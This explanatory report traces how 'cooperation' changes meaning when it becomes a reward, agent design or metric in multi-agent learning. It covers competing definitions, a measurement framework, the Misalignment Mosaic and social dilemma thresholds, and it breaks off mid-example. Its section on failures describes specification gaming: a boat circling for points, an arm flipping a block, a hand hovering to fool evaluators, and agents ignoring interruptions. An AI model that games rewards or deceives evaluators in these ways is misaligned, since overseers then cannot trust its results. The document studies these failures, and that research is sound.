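# How concepts such as cooperation change meaning when they become rewards, agent designs and metrics

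## How a word becomes a reward or a score

Multi-agent systems are groups of artificial agents, sometimes with people among them, that act in a shared environment. Examples include teams of robots, computer-controlled players in a strategy game, and programs built on language models that send each other messages. The people who build such systems usually want the agents to cooperate, and some also want them to divide their gains fairly. A computer can't work with the words "cooperation" and "fairness" directly, so a researcher has to replace them with a reward function, an agent design or a score. The replacement nearly always has a narrower meaning than the original word, and sometimes a different one.

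In this report, *specification drift* means a change in meaning between a concept stated in words and the reward, agent design or metric that stands for it. Nandi and Eliott use a related term, concept-to-code decay, for the loss of meaning as a multi-agent system moves from concept to deployment. The change is easy to miss because the word stays the same. A reader who sees the heading "cooperation" in a results table may never check the formula behind it.

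### Agents, rewards and returns

Much of the research on cooperating agents uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that collects cans. At each step it can search for a can, wait for someone to bring it one, or go back to its base to recharge. Searching collects more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and a robot with a flat battery needs rescuing. The robot chooses based on whether its charge is high or low, and its reward is the number of cans it collects.

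The robot is the *agent*. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed, for instance "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low". The *reward* is the number that arrives after each step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot collects two cans, then none, then one. With γ at 0.9, its return is 2 + 0 + 0.81 = 2.81. Training adjusts the policy only to increase its expected return, so if the robot's owner wanted a tidy building, tidiness counts only to the extent that the number of cans collected reflects it.

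Turning a word into a reward relies on what *Reinforcement Learning* calls the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that a suitable number exists for each goal, and a researcher may not have found the right one for a particular word.

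If two robots work in the building and each receives as its reward the total number of cans the pair collects, they have a *shared reward*. Each robot still has its own policy and sees only its own surroundings, and the two policies together form a joint policy. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024; revised September 2026) defines the whole field by this feature: "The shared reward function makes the problem cooperative". The usual formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It lists the agents, the states of the world, the actions open to each agent, the probability that one state leads to another, and what each agent can observe. It also has one reward function, R(s, **a**), which maps the state s and the agents' combined action **a** to a single number for the team. A more general model,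 the partially observable stochastic game, allows each agent its own reward, so "cooperative" adds only the requirement that all agents have the same one. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines its cooperative setting this way.

Defining cooperation by a shared reward is a sensible way to classify problems, but it doesn't describe how the agents behave. Suppose one robot brings in ten cans while the other sits on its charger all afternoon, and each receives a reward of ten. The next day the robots split the building between them and bring in five cans apiece, and each again receives ten. Most onlookers would call only the second afternoon cooperation, yet the returns are equal (ignoring discounting), and Amato defines an optimal joint policy as whichever set of policies has the highest value from the start. A common reward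 also doesn't guarantee coordination. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that agents with the same goal can still miscoordinate when each has different information.

### Four levels between a word and a number

Social scientists have long turned contested words into numbers. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that people who evaluate AI systems use political scientists' method for measuring concepts such as democracy and ideology. Their framework, a variant of one that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001, has four levels.

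The top level is the *background concept*, the broad and often contested set of meanings that a word carries. The *systematized concept* is the explicit definition the researcher chooses from these meanings for a particular study. The *measurement instrument* is the procedure, such as a classifier or a benchmark with its scoring rule, that turns this definition into numbers. The *measurements* are the numbers it produces.

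Four processes link the levels. Systematization narrows the background concept to the definition, and operationalization turns the definition into an instrument. Application means running the instrument on data. In interrogation, the researcher works back through the levels, asking whether the numbers and the instrument are valid (a later section describes the tests).

The main example in the paper is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To systematize it, a researcher picks particular groups and uses linguistics and social psychology to identify observable patterns in text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern becomes an *indicator*, a count of how often it occurs in one output of the system, and the researcher defines the amount of demeaning text as the sum of these counts. After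 completing this definition on paper, the researcher decides who will do the counting (sociolinguists, members of the groups, paid crowdworkers), writes guidelines for them and runs pilot studies. The table compares this process with an invented treatment of "cooperation" for the two robots.

| Level | Demeaning text, after Wallach and colleagues | Cooperation between two robots (invented) |
|---|---|---|
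| Background concept | Any group, any sense of "demeaning" | Helping, dividing the work, keeping agreements, doing one's share |
| Systematized concept | The number of listed linguistic patterns aimed at chosen groups | Both robots search, and neither searches where the other has just been |
| Measurement instrument | Annotators, guidelines, a rule for adding up counts | Position logs, a rule for counting duplicated and idle minutes |
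| Measurements | A total for each output | 14 duplicated and 30 idle minutes in one shift |

Keeping the definition separate from the instrument helps readers distinguish disputes about the concept from disputes about how it is measured. An objection that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs concerns the concept, and anyone who knows the subject can join that discussion. A programming error that drops one pattern from the sum is a fault in the instrument. Without a written definition, people outside the research team can find out what conceptual choices it made only by reading code and annotation guidelines, which few of them will do.

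Wallach and colleagues claim that machine-learning researchers often appear to go directly from the word to the instrument, without a systematized concept. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and shorter version of the argument, says more bluntly that there is "little to no explicit systematization in between". Their clearest examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Both give a high-level definition of a stereotype but leave crowdworkers to decide whether, for instance, a factually true generalization about a group counts. Two workers may answer differently, and the score averages their answers without recording the disagreement.

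Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning do somewhat better. According to the 2025 paper, most of them include some light systematization, because their descriptions suggest whether they measure the accuracy of answers or the quality of reasoning steps. But they start from different ideas of what mathematical reasoning is, and some scores correlate with factors that should be irrelevant, such as how often particular numbers occur in the training data.

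Both papers argue a position, supporting it with earlier critiques and a handful of examples. They don't count how many benchmarks skip the definition, so "often" is a judgement. The examples do show that a benchmark can come into wide use without one. A researcher could easily make the same leap with the robots by going from "cooperation" to the number of cans the team collects. That number accurately measures something real, but the researcher hasn't explained why it should count as cooperation.

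The framework is meant for evaluating systems, particularly generative AI. A reward function also turns a definition into numbers. But whereas an evaluator reads a benchmark score after the system is built, a training algorithm repeatedly changes the agent in whatever direction raises the reward. A gap between the word and the number can therefore shape the agent as well as mislead someone reading the score.

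### The gap between intention and implementation

AI safety researchers have their own terms for turning an intention into code. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) adopts Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini's distinction between the *ideal specification*, which is what the designer intended, and the *design specification*, which is what the designer implements. Misspecification is the gap between the two. For a reinforcement-learning system, the specification includes the environment and the training algorithm as well as the reward function.

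Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, add the *revealed specification*, which is what the system does once it is running. In their example, the ideal specification is that a robot moves a mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification might be a formula that adds points for keeping away from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is whatever the robot then does. They find the same three layers in offices, where managers want employees to understand a topic, so they require everyone to attend a yearly training session, and employees attend but mostly ignore it.

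The reward is the most obvious source of a mismatch between what a designer wants and what an agent learns, because most goals are hard to measure and designers settle for something easier. Kenton and colleagues show that the environment and the learning algorithm can also cause a mismatch. If the environment contains simulated people, their quirks may differ from those of real people, and an agent trained in the simulation may do badly with real people. The algorithm matters because Q-learning and SARSA, two common choices, estimate future reward differently. When someone can interrupt the agent and override its actions, Q-learning converges to a policy that ignores the interruptions and SARSA does not. A designer who wants the agent to ignore interruptions but picks SARSA has therefore misspecified the task, even if every reward is correct.

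The safety vocabulary and the four levels overlap, but they start from different points. An ideal specification assumes that the designer knows what she wants. Kenton and colleagues ask whose wishes should count, a single person's, a company's or all of humanity's, and leave the question open. Wallach and colleagues begin one step earlier, with a word that has competing meanings. This step matters for cooperation. A designer may intend "a high team score", implement it without a mistake and see exactly the behaviour she had in mind, so that the ideal and design specifications match. But if she reports the result as "cooperation", she has picked one of many meanings, and her readers may have another in mind.

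### Three failures that are easily confused

A score can part company with its concept in several ways, and the remedies differ.

The definition may be wrong before training begins. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars, with high ratings intended for strong candidates. Because the tool learned from the résumés of people Amazon had already hired, its objective was in effect to give high ratings to candidates who resembled them. After several months, the engineers discovered that the tool marked down résumés with female-coded wording, such as a mention of a women's chess club. It is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice. The tool met its objective without exploiting a loophole, but the engineers' choice of data had already changed the meaning of "strong candidate" to "similar to past hires".

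In reward hacking, by contrast, an agent gains reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The best-known case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but points come from hitting targets along the route, not from progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

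*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the points for targets acted as a shaping reward, a bonus along the way that makes a distant goal easier to learn. A shaping reward is guaranteed not to change the best policy if it is potential-based, meaning it depends only on the change in some measure of progress from one state to the next. With potential-based shaping, a boat that circled back to where it started would earn no net bonus for the loop, ignoring discounting. But the targets in the lagoon gave points on every lap, so going in circles became the best policy.

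The flaw in the boat's score also existed before training, which is why people confuse reward hacking with a wrong definition. The difference is what optimization contributes. When a player drives round the course in the ordinary way, points roughly track progress, and the score looks like a reasonable measure of racing. Points stop tracking progress only when a search for points reaches the lagoon. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution of this kind, where a weaker one misses it and stays closer to what the designer intended. The flaw in Amazon's tool did not depend on such a discovery, because any model that met the objective well would have favoured people like the past hires.

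The two failures also differ in how easily people recognize them. Anyone watching the boat can tell that it is not racing. Another example from Krakovna and colleagues is just as easy to recognize. A robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. People agree on what "stacked" means, so designers can fix the reward by adding the missing conditions (top face above bottom face, red block aligned with blue). "Cooperation" has no such agreed outcome, so two observers can watch the same pair of robots and disagree about whether anything needs fixing.

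*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives its small test environments both a reward that the agent sees and a performance function that it never sees. A high reward with poor hidden performance exposes an agent that has exploited the reward. But a researcher has to write the hidden function too. If both functions define "cooperation" as team score, the two numbers will agree and the method will detect nothing.

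Human judgement has a similar weakness. OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations and human feedback to avoid a faulty reward, which seems right for boat racing, since people can recognise a finished race. Even on tasks this clear, feedback can fail. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that evaluators believed it had grasped the object. When a word is contested, each judge also applies their own definition, as the crowdworkers on the stereotype benchmarks did.

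A last kind of failure occurs while agents are running. Even if the definition and the training were adequate, the working meaning of the task can shift during a long interaction. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) may illustrate this with a simulation of New York City in which language-model agents try to reach their destinations while adversarial agents mislead them. Repeated steering, the most common attack with 673 episodes, cut the share of agents that arrived to 39.8 percent. The most prominent failure was confusion under conflicting advice, in which agents could not reconcile their original plan with repeated redirection. Agents also drifted from the overall route after a local correction. The analysis was based on existing logs and showed agents losing a plan, but it did not measure any change in what a concept meant to them. The case therefore shows how such a shift could happen but is not quite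 an instance of one.

Several agents together can also fail where each alone would not. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) argues that when each agent optimizes its own imperfect metric, the actions of the others can break the link between that metric and its goal. For example, fishing fleets in separate regions may each take a catch that looks safe locally but together cause the stock to collapse. Manheim names five routes to such failures: accidental steering, coordination failure, adversarial optimization, tampering with another agent's inputs, and taking over its goal. He excludes systems that never try to optimize for social preferences such as fairness, which he regards as more basic design failures.

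The main subject here is specification drift, which mainly means a wrong definition that is already in place when training starts. The term also covers reward hacking and drift at run time when they follow from that definition. For example, if "cooperation" has become "team score" and training then finds a strange way to raise the team score, the exploit counts as specification drift. The term does not cover an agent that profits from a simulator bug when everyone agrees on what the agent should have done.

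## What researchers have meant by cooperation

To say that a reward defines cooperation wrongly, we need some idea of the right definition, and researchers have disagreed about that for decades. In 1996, a panel of four discussed the word at a British workshop on multi-agent systems and ended up with three definitions. *On cooperation in multi-agent systems* (Doran, Franklin and colleagues, 1997), the write-up of the session, describes the field's usage as "at best unclear and at worst highly inconsistent".

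Franklin's definition was the broadest, since it allowed that agents can cooperate without intending to. His example was a group of robots that gather pucks. Each robot drives in a straight line until it meets an obstacle, then backs off and drives in another direction. To an observer the robots seem to be working together, though each is only following its own routine.

Doran defined cooperation by what agents' actions achieve. In his account, agents cooperate if they share a goal that none could reach alone and their actions tend to achieve it, as when two robots carry a large object. They also cooperate if their actions serve other agents' goals as well as their own, for example when two robots are building towers in different colours and one passes the other a brick of the colour it needs.

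Norman's definition of cooperation requires an intention to act together. He argued that two people painting the same house are not cooperating if neither knows or cares that the other is painting it too. He also described a lorry that moves to the inside lane as a car comes up behind. The car's driver takes this for cooperation, but the lorry driver may be getting ready for his exit. Norman concluded that an observer can't tell whether agents are cooperating just by watching them. That makes his definition the hardest of the three to turn into a reward, because a reward function usually depends only on what happens in the environment.

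### Sharing information or sharing a reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning chose definitions that were easier to program. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared independent learners with "cooperative" ones, meaning agents that shared information while they learned. They could share what they were currently sensing, whole episodes (records of what an agent sensed, did and received) or the policies they had learned so far. The agents were hunters that chased randomly moving prey around a grid and could see only nearby cells.

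Sharing reports interfered with training when the hunters could see only a very short distance, because a partner couldn't stay with the prey long enough for the other hunter to learn to catch up. Hunters that shared policies or episodes learned faster than independent ones but ended up no better at the task. Cooperation helped most clearly when a catch required two hunters. The cooperative hunters started slowly but reached a level that the independent ones never did. In that task Tan also used a broader meaning of cooperation, which included hunters that only sensed their partner's position and sent it nothing.

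Another definition concerns what the agents are trying to maximize. Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, trace it to the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, for whom agents are fully cooperative if they have the same utility function and so rank every outcome identically. Boutilier already used the idea in his 1996 paper *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, and the shared reward by which Amato defines the whole field comes from it. In *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, Boutilier (1999) treats coordination as a problem that agents with identical interests still have to solve, and has them reason about whether a situation that requires coordination is worth entering.

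The same agents can be cooperative by Tan's definition but not by Boutilier's, or the reverse. Two hunters that exchange policies while chasing prey that either can catch alone are cooperative by Tan's definition. But only the hunter that makes the catch is rewarded, so their rewards differ and they are not cooperative by Boutilier's. In the task where a catch requires both hunters, each gets the same reward when they succeed and the same small penalty when they don't. Their rewards are therefore identical at every step, which makes them fully cooperative by Boutilier's definition. Tan used hunters of this kind, ignoring each other, as the *independent* group in the comparison.

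Researchers still use "cooperation" for both a reward structure and a kind of behaviour. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls a setting "cooperative" when all agents have a common reward, and "mixed-motive" when each has its own and their interests partly conflict. It also reviews how agents can come to cooperate in mixed-motive settings. Cooperation there is behaviour the agents have to achieve, whereas agents with a common reward are called cooperative before they have done anything.

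### Coordination with and without goodwill

Coordination is the word researchers most often confuse with cooperation. In their 1994 survey, *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, Malone and Crowston define coordination as managing dependencies between activities, so people whose activities don't depend on one another have nothing to coordinate. If three workers in a machine shop need the same machine, they can manage that dependency by using it in order of arrival, keeping to assigned time slots, letting a manager decide or bidding for it.

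This definition does not specify motives. The three workers may be friends or rivals, and Malone and Crowston treat both cooperation and competition as forms of coordination, adding in a footnote that cooperation usually implies shared goals. Their earlier *What is Coordination Theory and How Can It Help Design Cooperative Work* (1990) tied coordination to activities "performed to achieve a goal", but the goal could belong to an observer. Two designers may disagree strongly about a product, and an observer can still judge their coordination by the quality of the final design. One person working alone can also coordinate, by putting interdependent tasks in a sensible order.

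Some researchers define cooperation as coordination with an added condition about motives. In *Multiagent Systems and Societies of Agents*, a 1999 textbook chapter, Huhns and Stephens define cooperation as coordination among nonantagonistic agents, and negotiation as coordination among competitive or simply self-interested agents. They judge the degree of coordination by how well the agents avoid wasted activity, for instance by not competing for the same resource or getting stuck waiting for each other.

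Nwana, Lee and Jennings (1996), in *Co-ordination in software agent systems*, had distinguished cooperation from coordination differently. They argue that if a person is running towards you and you step out of the way, you have coordinated with the runner but not cooperated. Huhns and Stephens's definition would seem to count this as cooperation, because neither of you is antagonistic. Nwana and colleagues also think that agents can cooperate and still behave incoherently because they have mistaken beliefs about each other. That can't happen under Huhns and Stephens's definition, which makes cooperation a kind of coordination. Researchers who cite one work for the distinction will therefore classify some behaviour differently from those who cite the other.

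### Cooperation as a costly choice

In game theory, cooperation is usually a move. Axelrod and Hamilton's "The Evolution of Cooperation" (1981) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. In an invented example, two delivery robots each have five parcels and must choose whether to deliver them. Every delivered parcel earns each robot one point, but the robot that carries it uses battery charge worth 1.5 points.

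If both robots deliver, each gets 10 points for the ten parcels and loses 7.5 for delivering, a net gain of 2.5. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one delivers, it gets 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 while the idle robot gets 5. A robot therefore does 2.5 points better by staying idle, whatever its partner does, but both do worse when both stay idle than when both deliver. Delivering is the cooperative move, and a program whose only rule is "always deliver" cooperates in this sense. Nandi and Eliott cite such rule-following agents as a case where researchers judge cooperation by the outcome, regardless of how the agents work inside. In longer games with many small actions, no single move is the cooperative one, so some researchers instead count behaviour as cooperative when it meets a threshold.

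Researchers in a stricter tradition ask whether the agent gave something up. Nandi and Eliott distinguish *strategic* cooperation, which rests on mutual benefit, from *sacrificial* cooperation, in which an agent accepts a loss for the sake of others with no guarantee that they will return the favour. A robot's delivery today is strategic if the robot expects its partner to deliver tomorrow, but sacrificial if it knows that its partner never will.

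Defining cooperation as sacrifice is also hard to reconcile with defining it as shared reward. If two agents always receive the same reward, neither can give up reward for the other's benefit, because whatever lowers its own return lowers its partner's by the same amount. Agents that are "fully cooperative" in Boutilier's sense therefore can't cooperate by sacrifice, at least if sacrifice means giving up reward.

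The Cooperative AI research programme defined cooperation in terms of welfare. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) describe problems of cooperation as those in which agents look for ways to improve their joint welfare. They consider this relatively unambiguous for any given situation and set of agents. Under this definition, cooperation doesn't require sacrifice. It is less clear whether joint welfare has improved when one agent gains a lot and another loses a little, since "joint" could mean that the total rises or that nobody ends up worse off.

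### Ten parcels and an idle robot

These definitions can conflict even in a single episode. Ten parcels are waiting at a depot. Robot A makes ten trips and delivers them all, while robot B stands idle in a side bay. Each delivery gives both robots one point, and for now the reward doesn't depend on the battery. The table gives the episode's scores on four plausible measures of cooperation.

| Score | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
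|---|---|---|---|
| Team return | Parcels delivered, out of ten | 10 | Fully cooperative |
| Equality of reward | Smaller return divided by larger | 10 ÷ 10 = 1 | Fully cooperative |
| Dependence between actions | A's deliveries with B present, minus A's deliveries with B removed | 10 − 10 = 0 | Not cooperative |
| Cost borne for the other | Units of charge spent on trips that earn the other robot points | A: 10, B: 0 | A cooperated, B did not |

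As with the can-collecting robots, the team return does not show who did the work. Du and colleagues explain that this affects learning because agents receive a single team reward, whichever of them earned it. B receives ten points while standing still, so it may learn to stand still. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

The equality score is perfect because the designer chose a shared reward, which makes the two robots' returns match however they behave. The score therefore carries no information about B. If the designer had rewarded each robot for its own deliveries, the same movements would have produced returns of 10 and 0 and an equality score of 0 ÷ 10 = 0.

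Calculating the dependence score requires a second run without B, because the log of one episode doesn't show what A would have done alone. The choice of comparison also matters. Suppose the depot has one narrow doorway, and A makes ten deliveries when B waits in the side bay but would make only six if B kept driving in and out. By waiting, B manages a dependency, which Malone and Crowston could reasonably call coordination. But removing B also clears the doorway, so A still makes ten deliveries and the score is zero. Comparing B's waiting with B's driving would instead give a score of 10 − 6 = 4.

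The last score depends on whether the reward counts the charge that A used. Here it did not, so A lost no reward by delivering. If each trip instead subtracts 1.5 points from its carrier's reward, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, A ends with 10 − 15 = −5 and B with 10, and A has made a sacrifice. If each trip subtracts half a point, A ends with 5, more than the zero it would have had by leaving the parcels where they were. A then has a selfish reason to deliver, and B's gain is a by-product.

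Other published definitions disagree about the robots in the same way. The robots exchanged no information, so Tan would class them as independent. They had no joint intention, so Norman would say they did not cooperate, while Boutilier's definition made them fully cooperative before they delivered anything. All four numbers in the table are correct. The disagreement is about which of them should be called cooperation, so a better sensor or a longer experiment would not resolve it.

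### The Misalignment Mosaic

Nandi and Eliott argue that misalignment, a mismatch between what a system does and what people wanted from it, can begin with the words designers use for what they are building, though researchers often treat it as a technical failure. They call their framework for tracing it the *Misalignment Mosaic*. They illustrate the problem with the well-known drawing that looks like a rabbit or a duck depending on the viewer. Similarly, two researchers may analyse the same testbed and disagree about whether it shows coordination or cooperation.

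They name three drivers. The first is the ambiguity between coordination and cooperation, terms that many authors use interchangeably. The second is "conceptual fluctuation", in which a key term changes meaning between a system's architecture, its agents' behaviour, its evaluation and the way observers describe it. The third is "semantic instability", in which nothing fixes the term's meaning, so it drifts between subfields, implementations and observers. The last two overlap a good deal, and it can be hard to tell which one a given case shows. The useful difference seems to be that fluctuation can happen within a single project, whereas instability also occurs between research communities that never talk to each other.

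The framework itself has four components: terminological inconsistency, interpretive ambiguity, concept-to-code decay, and morality as cooperation.

Nandi and Eliott argue that, without documentation standards, researchers apply similar terms to agents that are built quite differently. They cite a review by Juziuk and colleagues of design patterns for multi-agent systems, which are reusable solutions that engineers document for one another. The review found no standard templates and poor descriptions of how the patterns relate to each other.

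Interpretive ambiguity arises when an observer has to judge whether agents are cooperating. Robots harvesting a field look cooperative because they contribute to one task, but they may only be following preset movement patterns that keep them from overlapping, without adapting to each other. Self-driving cars at a four-way stop could likewise be following fixed traffic rules or yielding to each other case by case. According to Nandi and Eliott, an observer's verdict depends on how each agent works internally, the patterns that arise when the agents interact, and the setting in which people see them, including how someone has described the task.

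Concept-to-code decay is the component closest to specification drift. Nandi and Eliott divide a project into five stages: conceptual model, setup and design, prototype, testbed and evaluation, and deployment and evolution. As the project moves through these stages, it becomes less abstract and its details become fixed. Along the way, developers may overlook the mechanisms meant to make the agents cooperate or adapt, so that a system meant to cooperate does so only partly or merely coordinates.

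They don't follow an actual system through the stages, but the parcel robots can illustrate what the loss might look like. In the conceptual model, the designers write that a robot that has finished its own round should help one that has fallen behind. During setup, they give both robots a point per parcel, expecting help to emerge because it raises the total. In the prototype, each robot observes only its immediate surroundings, to keep the computation small, so neither can tell when the other has fallen behind. On the testbed, the team scores well in parcels per hour because one robot happens to be fast. The warehouse then receives robots described as cooperative. Each decision was reasonable on its own, but limiting what the robots could sense made helping impossible, and nobody would have found that problem by reviewing the reward function.

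Nandi and Eliott use the fourth component to explain why they think "cooperation" is a riskier word than others. Morality-as-Cooperation is the theory that moral rules are rooted in cooperation. Nandi and Eliott rely on a study by Curry and colleagues (2019), who looked at seven kinds of cooperative behaviour across 60 societies and found them strong candidates for universal moral rules. If people connect cooperation with morality this closely, calling agents "cooperative" implies approval. An observer who sees agents coordinate may call it cooperation and then assume that the agents are trustworthy or would accept a loss to help someone, when they may only be maximizing a team score. Nandi and Eliott call this a moral overreading and expect it to affect how people evaluate, trust and regulate such systems.

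The theory doesn't support the warning well, though. According to Nandi and Eliott, one of the seven behaviours that Curry and colleagues studied was coordination to mutual advantage. If so, coordination is one kind of cooperation, and an observer who sees well-coordinated robots as cooperative is using the word correctly. The observer would be mistaken to infer a willingness to make sacrifices from behaviour that showed only mutual benefit. That overreading is still a plausible danger, but it comes from confusing strategic with sacrificial cooperation more than from confusing coordination with cooperation.

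### How well the argument holds

*Cooperation as a Black Box* is a conceptual paper with no experiments. Its best-supported claim is that researchers use "cooperation" inconsistently, which Tan's hunters and the 1996 panel support. Its claims that this inconsistency misleads readers and causes systems to fail rest on reasoning and hypothetical cases.

Nandi and Eliott also decline to define cooperation, understandably, because they don't want to impose one definition on so many disciplines. But they need some standard to say that observers *misread* coordination as cooperation, and they seem to use several. They say the harvesting robots don't cooperate because the robots don't adapt to each other, but in the discussion of morality the missing element is sacrifice. Huhns and Stephens would probably say that the robots do cooperate, since they avoid getting in each other's way and are not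 antagonists.

The idea of decay has a similar problem, because a concept can lose content when it is turned into code only if it had definite content to begin with. Nandi and Eliott allow that designers may have defined cooperation clearly at the start, but they spend much of their paper criticizing designers for not doing so. If designers went straight from the word to a team reward, the shortcut that Wallach and colleagues describe in AI evaluation, there was no original definition to lose.

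An auditor could keep both ideas without a universal definition by asking the designers to write down at the outset what they mean by cooperation, then comparing each later stage with that text. The result would apply only to that project, but another auditor could check it. Nandi and Eliott are developing a questionnaire, the Mosaic Reflection Sheet, that may serve this purpose.

To test the claim about terminology, researchers could draw a random sample of papers with "cooperative" in the title and have independent coders record which definition each one uses. The claim gains support if definitions vary within a subfield or if coders often can't find one. If nearly every paper in a subfield states and uses the same definition, the problem mostly affects readers from outside it, and a glossary might be enough.

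Whether people read moral meaning into the word "cooperative" is easy to test. Researchers could show participants the same recording of two robots, describing the robots as "cooperative" to some, "coordinated" to others, and "trained to maximize a team score" to the rest. They could then ask whether one robot would help the other at a cost to itself, and how far participants would trust the robots around people. Higher expectations of the robots called "cooperative" would support Nandi and Eliott, and finding no difference would be strong evidence against them. They cite work by Langer and colleagues suggesting that the terms used for algorithmic systems can bias how people judge them. This makes an effect likely, but doesn't show one for "cooperative". Researchers are worth testing separately, because they may well read the word as shorthand for a shared reward and expect nothing more.

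The claim about decay is the hardest to test. An investigator would have to follow real projects through their design documents, code and evaluations, and note where a stated property disappeared. The framework would gain support if projects with a written definition lost fewer properties than comparable projects without one. Evidence that most failures came from ordinary bugs or weak learning algorithms would weaken it, because clearer language would not have prevented those failures.

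In their discussion of interpretive ambiguity, Nandi and Eliott describe controlled experiments as urgently needed, but they conclude that the next step is shared terminology, not immediate experimentation. The order matters less than they suggest, because an experimenter needs a definition only for the study at hand and can get one before the whole field agrees. For example, in a study they cite, Jensen and colleagues used economic games to measure trust, generosity and coordination separately. The results suggested that people use strangers' accents to coordinate with them rather than to cooperate. Nandi and Eliott say on their project page, *Misalignment Mosaic* (2025), that they are now testing the framework on a multi-agent testbed and in a partnership between a person and an AI system.

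### The case for loose terms

Nandi and Eliott accept that loose terms help research by making room for new methods, but they object to this pair of words in particular because its ambiguity brings in moral judgements.

Some of the literature supports defining these terms broadly or in more than one way. Malone and Crowston deliberately chose an inclusive definition of coordination so that ideas could move between economics, organization theory and computer science. A narrower definition might have hidden the similarity between workers waiting for a machine and programs waiting for a processor. Doran and colleagues thought a universally acceptable definition of cooperation was unlikely, and expected the field to arrive at several types of cooperation that together would cover the range of cases. If everyone had adopted Norman's definition in 1996, agents with no internal representation of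 a joint commitment, such as the puck-gathering robots, could not have counted as cooperating.

The word's moral associations can also be useful. Dafoe and colleagues prefer "Cooperative AI" to neutral labels such as "multi-agent AI" or "game theory" because it conveys the social purpose of the research. In the same paper, they urge a technically precise definition of the term, since it could otherwise come to include related ideas such as aligned, trustworthy or beneficial AI. They evidently saw that a name's good associations can attract people but also lead them to assume too much.

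Papers can use "cooperation" in different senses with little harm if each one defines it. Tan's readers could see that "cooperative" meant sharing information, so those who preferred another sense were not misled. The harm comes when a researcher uses one sense of the word to build a reward and another to describe the result. If the parcel robots' designer had reported "a team return of ten under a shared reward", nobody would have inferred that B helped.

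## Cooperation as a threshold on behaviour in social dilemma games

In the parcel robots' Prisoner's Dilemma, delivering is the cooperative move, but in longer games made up of many small actions, no single action is the cooperative one. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore applies "cooperate" and "defect" to an agent's whole policy, which requires deciding how much of some behaviour makes a policy uncooperative.

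### From a move to a policy

They started from the four payoffs of a two-player game, which game theorists label R, P, S and T.

| Payoff | When a player receives it | Parcel robots |
|---|---|---|
| R (reward) | Both players cooperate | 2.5 |
| P (punishment) | Both defect | 0 |
| S (sucker) | The player cooperates and the other defects | −2.5 |
| T (temptation) | The player defects and the other cooperates | 5 |

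A game is a social dilemma if its payoffs meet four conditions:

1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: a player prefers mutual cooperation to being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S: two players can't do better by taking turns to exploit each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

Leibo and colleagues call T > R *greed*, because a player gains by exploiting a cooperator. They call P > S *fear*, because a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. The parcel robots' payoffs meet both conditions, which makes their game a Prisoner's Dilemma. A game with only greed is Chicken, and one with only fear is a Stag Hunt. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting together, but a lone hunter catches nothing.

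A *sequential social dilemma* extends these conditions to games with many steps. It consists of a game, a set of policies that cooperate and a set of policies that defect, with no policy in both sets. A researcher draws policies from the two sets, has them play whole episodes together and averages their returns. Pairs of cooperating policies give R, pairs of defecting policies give P, and mixed pairs give S and T. If the measured payoffs satisfy the inequalities, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

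So researchers have to define which policies cooperate before they can test whether the game is a dilemma. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that cooperativeness usually comes in degrees, and write that they are "forced to define" the sets of cooperating and defecting policies "by thresholding a continuous social behavior metric". Their example is aggressiveness, written α(π) for a policy π. The policy cooperates if α(π) is below a threshold α_c and defects if it is above a threshold α_d. A policy between the two thresholds belongs to neither set.

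### Moving the threshold

An invented example shows how much can depend on the choice. In an apple-picking game, each agent can fire a beam that removes its rival from play for a while. Policy L fires on 2 steps in every 100, M on 8 and H on 20. M fires almost at random, so it wastes time and seldom hits anything. The table shows how many apples each row's policy collects per episode.

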